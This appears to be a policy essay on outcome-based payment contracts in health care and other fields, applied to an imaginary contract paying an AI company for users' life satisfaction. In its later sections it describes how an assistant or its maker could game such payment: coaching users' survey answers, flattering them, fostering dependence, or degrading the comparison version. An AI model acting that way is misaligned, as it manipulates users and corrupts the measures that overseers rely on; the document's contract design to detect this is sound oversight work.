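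The evidence on health is weaker. The share of patients with controlled blood pressure or blood sugar rose from 75% to 85% between 2009 and 2016, while regional and national averages fell slightly. But doctors earned money for these measures. Song also had only averages for comparison, so the analysis couldn't adjust for differences between patients. One of Song's co-authors had also worked on the contract at the insurer.

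The mental health results are discouraging for anyone hoping to pay for wellbeing. Depression treatment only followed regional and national trends. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* reports that just five of the first 12 contracts made doctors responsible for the cost of mental health and addiction care. Patients under those five contracts used slightly fewer mental health services, and spending on them didn't change. The insurer has kept revising the contract, and since 2023 it has also paid for equity, according to *Alternative Payment Models and Diabetes Outcomes*.

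### Nine steps after a broken hip

In April 2010 the NHS in England began paying hospitals a bonus for each older patient with a broken hip who received every step on a list of recommended care. By 2012 the list had nine steps, including surgery within 36 hours, an assessment by a geriatrician, two memory tests and measures to prevent another fall. The bonus began at £445 and rose to £1,335 within two years, about 20% of the payment for the patient's care.

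In *Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling*, Grašič, Villaseñor and colleagues (2025) compared English hospitals with Welsh ones, which follow the same clinical guidelines and report to the same national audit but get no bonus. Before 2010, hardly any patients in either country received the full list. Over the next five years, the share who did rose by 52.5 percentage points more in England than in Wales, with 27 points of that coming in the first year, when the bonus was smallest. Shared care between surgeons and geriatricians improved by 56 points, but prompt surgery improved by only 13.

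A hospital that misses one step in a patient's care loses the whole of an all-or-nothing bonus, which could tempt it to give up on the remaining steps. Grašič and colleagues found no evidence that English hospitals did this, perhaps because the staff responsible for later steps didn't know about the earlier failure.

Payment depended on all of these steps but not on deaths, which the state records separately, so deaths are the better check. Grašič and colleagues cite a comparison in which deaths within 30 days fell by 1.7 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, equivalent to about 7,600 fewer deaths from 2010 to 2016. *Learning from England's Best Practice Tariff*, by Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues, found that American results stagnated between 2000 and 2016 while England's improved.

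O'Neill, Kreif and colleagues (2020) are less convinced. In *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs*, they compared 62 English hospital trusts that received bonuses with 49 that didn't. Surgery within 48 hours became 5.9 percentage points more common, but the death rate fell by an estimated 0.6 points only, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 0.4. Death rates in the two groups had already been following different trends, which can bias estimates from simpler methods.

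O'Neill and colleagues studied only the tariff's first year, when most patients still didn't get the full list. The comparison with Scotland covers a longer period, but its estimate of the tariff's effect includes anything else that improved hip care in England and not in Scotland. The tariff probably saved lives, but quite possibly fewer than 7,600.

NHS England's *2025/26 NHS Payment Scheme* (2025) still includes best-practice tariffs, though hospitals now receive the money by a different route. Healthcare Conferences UK's *Hip Fracture Summit 2025* cites audit figures showing that 58% of hip fracture patients had surgery by the day after they arrived, down from 68% in 2019. The hip fracture bonus doesn't itself create operating theatres, and it doesn't pay anyone to prevent fractures. The Royal College of Physicians reports that a quarter of patients had already had a fragility fracture,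 and at least half of those were not taking the drugs that might have protected their hip.

### Medicare's shared savings

Medicare has run a larger and looser version of the Massachusetts contract since 2012. Groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organisations, can keep part of the savings if they spend less than a benchmark and meet a quality standard. Those that also accept the most risk of losses can keep up to 75%.

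Medicare's ACO programme saved $7.4 billion in 2025, its highest total yet, and Medicare kept $2.5 billion of that (LaPointe, 2026, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*). These are CMS's own figures, and they measure savings against the benchmark rather than against similar patients elsewhere. Joining is voluntary, so organisations that expect to beat their benchmark have the most reason to join.

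Independent studies of the early years found smaller benefits. According to Song's summary, the organisations saved modest amounts and improved patients' experience over three years, but only some saved more than they received in bonuses. *The Effect of Network-Level Payment Models on Care Network Performance* includes an evaluation by McWilliams and colleagues, which found that organisations that joined in 2012 reduced spending but those that joined in 2013 did not.

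### Addiction treatment in Delaware and Kentucky

Delaware used to pay its outpatient addiction clinics whether or not anyone came. In 2001 it began to cut the monthly payment of clinics with too many empty places, and added small bonuses for clients who kept attending and who completed treatment. McLellan, Kemp and colleagues (2008) reported that clinics filled 54% of their places in 2001 and 95% in 2006. The share of clients who met the attendance targets rose from 53% to 70%. Clinics achieved this through changes such as opening in the evening.

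That study had no comparison group, and Kemp had helped to run the scheme for the state. Stewart and colleagues (2013) later compared Delaware with neighbouring Maryland. Waiting times fell by 13 days and clients stayed in treatment 22 days longer, though the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the payments from that of the training and monitoring that came with them. The scheme didn't pay directly for shorter waits, which makes that gain more convincing. Neither study shows that more people stopped using drugs.

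In a Kentucky pilot, the Medicaid insurer WellCare pays the addiction treatment company Wayspring a fixed amount for each member and makes it responsible for the full cost of the member's care. *Value-Based Pilot for Medicaid Members With Substance Use Disorder* (Leininger, 2026) compared 572 members who took part with 572 matched members who didn't. Monthly costs fell by $487 per person relative to the comparison group, from a baseline of about $2,200, and the use of medication for addiction rose by 6.5 percentage points.

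This evidence is promising but very early. The study followed people for only six months after they enrolled, and the confidence interval for the savings runs from $48 to $925. The participants had also chosen to engage with the company, and matching can't fully correct for that.

### Engines paid by the hour

The oldest contract design still in use comes from jet engine maintenance. In 1962 the British engine maker Bristol Siddeley offered to maintain a jet engine for a fixed sum per flying hour, and Rolls-Royce continued the practice after buying the company. Under an ordinary repair contract, by contrast, the maker earns more when an engine breaks.

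Guajardo and colleagues (2012) found that one manufacturer's engines were 25–40% more reliable under hourly contracts than under the other kind, after adjusting for customers' choice of contract. Payment wasn't based on reliability itself, and an airline is unlikely to miss that an engine has to be removed from the wing.

Hourly contracts also expose the maker to events it can't control. During the pandemic in 2020, Rolls-Royce's large engines flew 43% of their 2019 hours, and the company lost income from engines that worked. A wellbeing contract without a comparison group would similarly reduce an AI provider's pay if a recession lowered users' wellbeing.

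### The record side by side

The last column shows, in order, whether the contract ran for five years, whether it beat a comparison group, and whether the gain appeared on an audited or unrewarded measure.

| Contract | Paid for | Share at risk | Who measured | Result | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2009– | Spending below target, quality scores | Part of savings and losses, plus bonuses | Insurer, mostly from claims | Claims 11.7% lower | Yes / yes / yes for costs, unproven for health |
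| English hip fractures, 2010– | Nine steps, all completed | About 20% | Hospitals, through a national audit | Full care up 52.5 points | Yes / yes / probably, on deaths |
| Medicare shared savings, 2012– | Spending below benchmark | Up to 75% of savings | Medicare, mostly from claims | Modest early savings | Yes / yes, but small / yes for costs |
| Delaware addiction clinics, 2001– | Filled places, attendance, completion | Part of the monthly fee, plus small bonuses | Clinics, reporting to the state | Shorter waits, longer treatment | Yes / yes / partly |
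| Jet engines, 1962– | Hours flown | Nearly all of the maintenance fee | Airline and maker | 25–40% more reliable | Yes / yes / yes |
| Ways to Wellness, Newcastle, 2015–21 | Wellbeing score, hospital costs | 30% and 70% of outcome payments | Link workers and hospital records | Hospital costs 27% lower | Yes / yes, on costs / yes for costs, no for wellbeing |
| Kentucky addiction pilot, 2023– | Total cost of care | The full cost | Insurer, from claims | $487 a month lower | Too early / yes / yes for costs |
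| **Dropped or disappointing** | | | | | |
| UK family doctors, 2004– (Scotland left in 2016) | Up to 150 or so indicators | 20–25% of income, later 8% | Practices' own records | Little beyond the old trend after three years | Yes / weak / unclear |
| US hospital bonuses, 2013– | Quality scores | 1–2% | Medicare, from claims and surveys | Fewer pneumonia deaths, little else | Yes / mostly no / mostly no |
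| No Child Left Behind, 2002–15 | Pupils passing state tests | Sanctions on schools | States | Mathematics up, reading flat | Yes / yes / yes, in mathematics |

### What the survivors have in common

The successful contracts mostly paid providers to do useful things they could already do but weren't doing, rather than to discover how to make people well. Almost no hip patients in England were receiving the full list of care, and nearly half the treatment places in Delaware were empty. Doctors in Massachusetts could easily refer patients to a cheaper laboratory once they had a reason to.

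The contracts that lasted also relied on records kept for another purpose, such as insurance claims, a clinical audit or flight logs. This left less to dispute than in Utah's preschool loan or Britain's multiple sclerosis scheme, where the baseline or the comparison group was in doubt when the first payments were due. Several payers also gave practical help. The Massachusetts insurer sent doctors data on their own performance, and English hospitals already met to compare results.

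Cattel and Eijkenaar (2019) looked at 18 contracts that combine a budget with payment for quality and found that most also adjust for risk and use "virtual" targets. With virtual targets, the payer keeps paying ordinary bills and settles the difference later, so the provider doesn't run out of cash while it waits for its results.

The UK's scheme for family doctors had most of these advantages. It offered a lot of money for recognised good practice and used records that doctors already kept. Yet *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes a study of 400,000 patients, with seven years of monthly data, that found no detectable effect on care for high blood pressure. The most likely explanation is that family doctors were already improving, whereas hospitals treating broken hips had barely started. It is harder to explain why Maine's later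 incentives for addiction clinics didn't shorten waiting times when Delaware's contracts did. Weaker payments may be the reason, but so may many other differences between the two states.

Whether a contract lasts can also have little to do with its results. Medicare's hospital bonuses are written into federal law and cost Medicare almost nothing, because penalties on some hospitals fund the bonuses for others. No Child Left Behind passed all three tests in mathematics, but Congress replaced it in 2015 because states and teachers had come to hate it. Morales and colleagues found that recorded care got worse after Scotland dropped its performance payments to family doctors.

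Profit also helps contracts last, because it gives wealthy providers a reason to defend them. In 2025 about two-thirds of Medicare's shared savings went to the organisations that achieved them, and engine makers earn much of their profit from servicing. An AI company would defend a generous wellbeing contract just as hard, so the payer should write an end date into it and make renewal depend on the audit measure.

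### The Peterson playbook

PHTI's playbook is the most detailed guide to writing such contracts for digital health products. Many buyers now pay in full and reclaim money if the product misses its targets, an arrangement called a clawback. According to the playbook, buyers rarely enforce these terms as written. Sellers average good results with bad ones, and any shortfall usually becomes a discount on the next invoice instead of a refund. An executive at a large insurer told PHTI that every clawback they had seen was contentious.

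PHTI recommends two payments instead. The seller gets a monthly fee for each person who meaningfully uses the product, and the buyer withholds the rest until it has checked the results. For diabetes, PHTI suggests tying 70% of the contract's value to results. For depression and anxiety, it suggests only 20%, with 40% for engagement and 40% for visits, because buyers of mental health products mostly want to widen access to care.

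The advice comes from interviews, which are good evidence of what annoys buyers and sellers but weak evidence of what helps patients. No trial seems to have compared withholds with clawbacks for digital products. Among teachers, a bonus paid in advance and reclaimed after poor results worked better than an ordinary one. Massachusetts also recovers money from groups that overspend, though this is easier for an insurer that pays the same doctors every month. The case for withholds therefore still rests on practical grounds.

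The playbook's advice on measurement has more support. It recommends that trained staff or an independent surveyor administer the PHQ-9, and it discourages sellers from doing so themselves. The experience of Chicago's schools and Gujarat's factories is consistent with this advice.

The success rate PHTI proposes is a mistake, though, because it would count only people who stay engaged for a minimum period, which is four months for depression. Like the recovery rate of the NHS talking therapies service, it excludes everyone who leaves early, so the seller has little reason to care why they left.

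The engagement fee is the riskiest part to copy for AI. To count as engaged with a depression product, a person must complete an initial questionnaire and then, each month, attend one live session, finish two online modules or exchange two messages with the care team. This modest threshold makes sense for treatments that people tend to abandon too soon. But one insurer told PHTI about a seller that counts people as engaged only if they use its app on at least 80% of days. If the same rule applied to an app that lonely people talk to, the provider would be paid for their dependence on it.

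Most buyers in the playbook also want results within one to three years, but the first Massachusetts groups needed about four years before their savings exceeded their bonuses.

### Which conditions hold for AI products

A mental health app comes closest to meeting the conditions. A payer could copy the hip-fracture tariff and pay for a few steps, such as an independent assessment at the start, a prompt handover to a person in a crisis and a follow-up after treatment ends. It could check each step and look for the effect in hospital records. However, surgeons had good reason to think early operations help, and nobody has comparable evidence about which parts of a conversation with an AI therapist make people better. Delaware's payments for attendance might also suit an app, since most people stop using one within weeks, provided the payments end when the course does. An insurer that already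 pays for all of a person's care could also try Kentucky's approach, but only with people whose care is expensive enough for savings to show.

The jet-engine contract works for a general assistant when a business buys a countable result, such as a correctly processed invoice. It doesn't extend to wellbeing, because the company doesn't control a user's life as an engine maker controls an engine. The Massachusetts design doesn't fit wellbeing either, because it needs one organisation responsible for a person's care and one payer that sees the bills. A user may have three assistants, and nobody is billed when the user is unhappy. The hip-fracture tariff could cover a few situations where the right response is well established, such as when a user describes stroke symptoms.

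A companion chatbot meets almost none of the conditions. Paying for it by the hour would be the worst choice, even though that works well for engines. An engine maker can't talk an airline into another flight, but a chatbot can easily talk a lonely person into another hour. There is also no accepted list of steps that make companionship good for someone, and few outside records would show whether it had helped. A payer could still test how the chatbot handles a crisis, or whether it discourages users from seeing friends, but passing those tests is better as a condition of a fixed fee than as a way to earn a bonus.

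## A worked contract for an AI assistant

The contract in this example, including its prices and results, is imaginary. An employer, or an intermediary acting for users, enrols 40,000 consenting adults who already use an AI company's assistant. A lottery assigns 20,000 of them to a new version that the company designed to improve wellbeing, and the rest keep the ordinary version.

An independent surveyor asks everyone the UK's official question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", before the lottery and again a year later. Answers run from 0 to 10, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. (The real UK average was 7.5 in early 2026, according to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026).) The payer then applies this formula:

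payment per person with the new version = $60 + $400 × (average with the new version − average with the ordinary version)

If the new version makes people less satisfied, the same formula reduces the company's $60, and a drop of 0.15 points leaves it with nothing. Without this rule, a company whose new version had no effect would still profit from chance, because it would be paid for random increases in measured satisfaction and lose nothing for random decreases.

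With 20,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the measured gain is 1.96 × 2 × √(2 ÷ 20,000), or about ±0.04 points. That margin is worth $16 per person, or $320,000 in total. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first cuts the margin to about ±0.03 points.

Governments have signed similar but smaller contracts. South Carolina agreed to pay for nurses' visits to mothers and their children. According to the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab, the results of a randomised trial would determine the success payments. Payment for preventing premature births, for example, began at a 13.5% reduction. *Pay for Success Interim Results*, from the South Carolina Nurse-Family Partnership Study, reports no statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes in the contract. The result for premature births still qualified for a possible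 payment, though the state paid nothing after deducting some Medicaid spending. A contract should therefore specify whether a gain that could be due to chance counts. The worked contract counts such gains because chance can also cost the company money.

Denver's contract for supportive housing ended better for its investors. The Urban Institute evaluated the programme in a randomised trial of 724 people. Pagosa Daily Post's *Denver Housing Program So Successful, Federal Government Offers Millions to Expand It* reports that the city paid investors $10.6 million after the programme met its goals. Denver's next project also uses a randomised design and runs until 2029, according to US Treasury's *City of Denver, Colorado*.

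### Four possible results

The table leaves out the fixed $60, which the company gets in every case.

| What happens | Bonus under a careless contract | Bonus under this contract |
|---|---:|---:|
| The new version raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points | $40 | $40 |
| Both groups rise by 0.3 points for other reasons | $120, if it compares before and after | $0 |
| The new version does nothing, but its unhappiest fifth of users leave | $280, if it surveys only those who stay | $0 |
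| The company's survey shows a gain of 0.3 and the independent one 0.05 | $120, if it trusts the company | $20, and an audit begins |

**A real gain.** In the first case the company earns $100 per person, or $2 million in total, including an $800,000 bonus. Chance could easily move the bonus from $40 per person to anywhere between $24 and $56. A gain of 0.1 points would be a good result. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) puts the effect of unemployment at 0.46 points, so finding work for about 4,300 unemployed people among the 20,000 users would also raise the average by about 0.1.

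It is also about as much as anyone could hope for from a change to everyday technology. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* found that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by the equivalent of about 0.12 points on this scale. Northeastern Global News reports that the Facebook and Instagram trials recruited about 35,500 people in total, so 40,000 is ambitious but not absurd.

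Average life satisfaction across a country can change enough from year to year to hide an assistant's effect. World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report Summary 2026* (2026) gives the UK average as 7.66 in 2020, 7.39 in 2021 and 7.54 in 2022. At these prices, a company with a before-and-after contract would have lost its whole fee for 2021 and earned a $60 bonus for 2022, even if its assistant had no effect in either year.

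**Missing users.** If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 7, the lowest-scoring fifth average about 4.2. If those users are missing from the survey, the overall average rises to 7.7, although nobody is happier. To prevent this, the surveyor follows up with everyone in the lottery, including people who deleted the app in the first week.

The follow-up has to reach almost everyone. Losing only the 200 unhappiest of the 20,000 people would raise the average by about 0.05 points and the bonus by $22 per person. Ordinary research standards are too loose. When a study loses 10% of people overall, the US Office of Population Affairs (2023) accepts a difference of about 6 percentage points between the groups' dropout rates. If the unhappiest 13% of one group and the unhappiest 7% of the other went missing, this would create a false gain of 0.2 points, worth $80 per person.

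Those are worst cases, since some happy people leave too. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who started with higher wellbeing were less likely to answer the second survey. Most of those who didn't answer had left the platform where the researchers had recruited them, and about 92% of those still on it answered. So a payer should collect each person's phone number, postal address and the name of a friend at the start, rather than rely on an account the person may close.

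**Two surveys that disagree.** The company may run its own survey to guide its work. Its result could differ from the independent one without any cheating, for example if it asked only people who still open the app, or asked them straight after a pleasant conversation. But a gap of 0.25 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should first check whom the company surveyed and when, then read a sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this. If the assistant has been coaching people on their answers, the independent result may be too high as well, so the payer should hold the $20 until the audit ends.

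### Why the ordinary version needs protection

The company controls both versions, which creates a problem that a clinic in a drug trial doesn't have. Making the ordinary version 0.1 points worse would earn the company the same $40 as making the new one 0.1 points better. It could get the same effect just by leaving a known fault unfixed in the ordinary version until the year was over.

The company would also have a reason to keep a successful improvement from everyone else, because adding it to the ordinary version would close the gap and end the bonus. The contract could address this by continuing to pay for the last measured gain for a fixed period after the company releases the improvement to all its users.

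The contract should require the company to give people in the comparison group the same product and general updates as its other customers. The payer can check this by sending identical test questions from accounts in the comparison group and accounts outside the trial. Freezing the ordinary version on the day of signing would also prevent the company from sabotaging it, but after a year the payer would be comparing a new model with an outdated one.

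Even an honest comparison of two versions can't detect harm that both cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. They didn't work significantly more or less.

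Two weeks after the trial they were still less lonely, though by then 24% of them and 34% of the other group had dropped out. The trial found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing, so a contract that pays only for life satisfaction might miss this kind of harm even if it compares users with a group that had no AI.

The payer could also recruit volunteers to stop using assistants for two weeks, and ask them about loneliness. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly 1,600 people who stop and another 1,600 who carry on as usual. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who would accept $40 a week to stop, and at that rate paying 1,600 people for two weeks would cost $128,000. The payer would use the result to decide whether to renew the contract, but it wouldn't change the company's bonus.

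### The clauses

| Clause | Warning sign it answers |
|---|---|
| Someone independent runs the lottery after the first survey | The groups differ in age, health or starting score |
| Users know there are two versions but not which one they have | Scores rise mostly among people who think they have the new one |
| The ordinary version matches what other customers get | The comparison group's replies get worse |
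| The surveyor follows up everyone in the lottery | More people are missing from one group than from the other |
| Both sides sign the analysis plan before the year begins | Someone proposes a new comparison after seeing the results |
| The company can't see survey dates or individual answers | The assistant talks more about progress just before a survey |
| The contract forbids more flattery than at the start | Test conversations show the assistant agreeing with bad plans |
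| The surveyor also asks unpaid questions about loneliness, symptoms and time with friends | Life satisfaction rises but nothing else improves |
| The payer compares how many people score 4 or lower | The average rises while more people do badly |
| A gap of more than 0.1 points between the two surveys starts an audit | The company's results look much better than the surveyor's |
| The bonus stops at a gain of 0.3 points unless a second survey confirms it | The gain is larger than almost any trial has found |
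| Both groups get the same help in a crisis | Referrals differ between the versions |
| The contract ends after a fixed term | The company wants to renew before the payer has the unpaid results |

Users shouldn't know which version they have, because some would report feeling better simply from knowing they had the "wellbeing" one. This is compatible with honest consent. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind randomised 992 people between versions of an assistant, then told everyone at the end which version they'd had, including those who had dropped out. Some users will guess, especially if the new version behaves very differently, so the surveyor should ask users which version they think they had.

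Users should also keep their version until after the final survey. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. A survey in that week would partly measure how people felt about losing it.

The questions that don't affect payment should include how satisfied users are with the time they spend with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that three weeks with a flattering assistant lowered this satisfaction.

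At $10 an answer, the two surveys of 40,000 people would cost $800,000, as much as the bonus in the first case. That bonus is also tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue, so a large company might not bother to compete for it. The contract makes more sense if the payer provides the new version to a million people, still surveys only the 40,000, and pays a bonus for all million based on the gain measured in the surveys. A gain of 0.1 would then earn the company $40 million.

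### What the contract still misses

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, such as the easily manipulated 2% in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In this contract, 2% would be 400 people. If each of them lost 2 points, more than four times the effect of unemployment, and everyone else gained 0.1, the average would still rise by 0.058. The company would then earn a bonus of $23 per person.

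It helps to compare how many people in each group score 4 or lower. If about 10% of each group would normally do so, the margin of error on the difference is around 0.6 percentage points, or 120 people. The payer would notice if 400 people fell from 6 to 4, but not if they fell from 4 to 2, so it should also compare the lowest scores. If only 50 people got worse, any survey would probably miss them, and only crisis records or complaints might reveal them.

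People who never signed the contract can also gain or lose. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when a user gives time and attention to an AI companion, a partner or friend gets less. With everyone's permission, the surveyor could also question people close to the users. But with 2,000 of them for each version, the margin of error would be ±0.12 points, and the effect on a friend is probably smaller than the effect on the user, so the survey could miss it.

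Many things that improve a life take more than a year to show results. An assistant that helps someone retrain or leave an unhappy marriage may lower her satisfaction this year and raise it for the next twenty. An assistant could also make someone content now and dependent later. In South Carolina, researchers planned to keep following mothers and children after the payment period ended, and an AI payer could do the same with both groups. It could also hold back part of the bonus until the later results are in, as long as a comparison group that lasts for years is still fair.

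Privacy is a problem even if the payer sees only group averages. The surveyor will hold 40,000 people's answers about their lives, and an auditor may read some of their conversations. If the payer is an employer, staff may not feel free to refuse. Google DeepMind let participants delete their answers and conversations after its trial, and users here should be able to do the same. However, if unhappy people delete their answers more often, the average rises, just as it does when they leave. The surveyor could reduce this problem by offering to erase names and conversations immediately while keeping an anonymous score, and by reporting how many people in each group refuse.

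Finally, someone has to set the price of a point, which is $400 in this contract. HM Treasury values one extra point of life satisfaction for one person for a year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, and the Centre for Economic Performance puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices. The contract pays about 2% of that.

The Treasury's price is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the government's value for a year in full health, about £70,000. It assumes that people without health problems score 8 and that a life as bad as death scores 1, so each of the 7 points in between is worth about £10,000. If a life as bad as death scored 2, as a small British study found, a point would be worth nearly £12,000. The higher estimate, about £16,000, comes from the effect of extra income on life satisfaction.

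These figures are for judging whether public projects are worth their cost. They suggest the most a payer should offer, but a company may accept far less, because giving an improved assistant to one more person costs it little. A lower price also limits the damage when the measure is wrong. At £15,920 a point, the ±0.04 margin of error alone would be worth nearly £13 million across 20,000 people, and the company would have much more to gain from manipulating the survey than at a lower price.

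The Treasury's method also gives a rise from 3 to 4 the same value as a rise from 7 to 8. A payer who cares more about misery could pay $800 for a point gained by someone who starts at 4 or lower and $300 for anyone else. This is a moral choice in which the company has a financial interest, because it may know which group it can help more cheaply. Using the official price is also a moral choice, because it weights every gain equally. In Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asks the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she will update the 2021 guidance, and she replies that the government's new manual for judging public spending "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing". An intermediary could instead let the users it represents vote on the price, and so decide how much of their own money to spend on each other's happiness.
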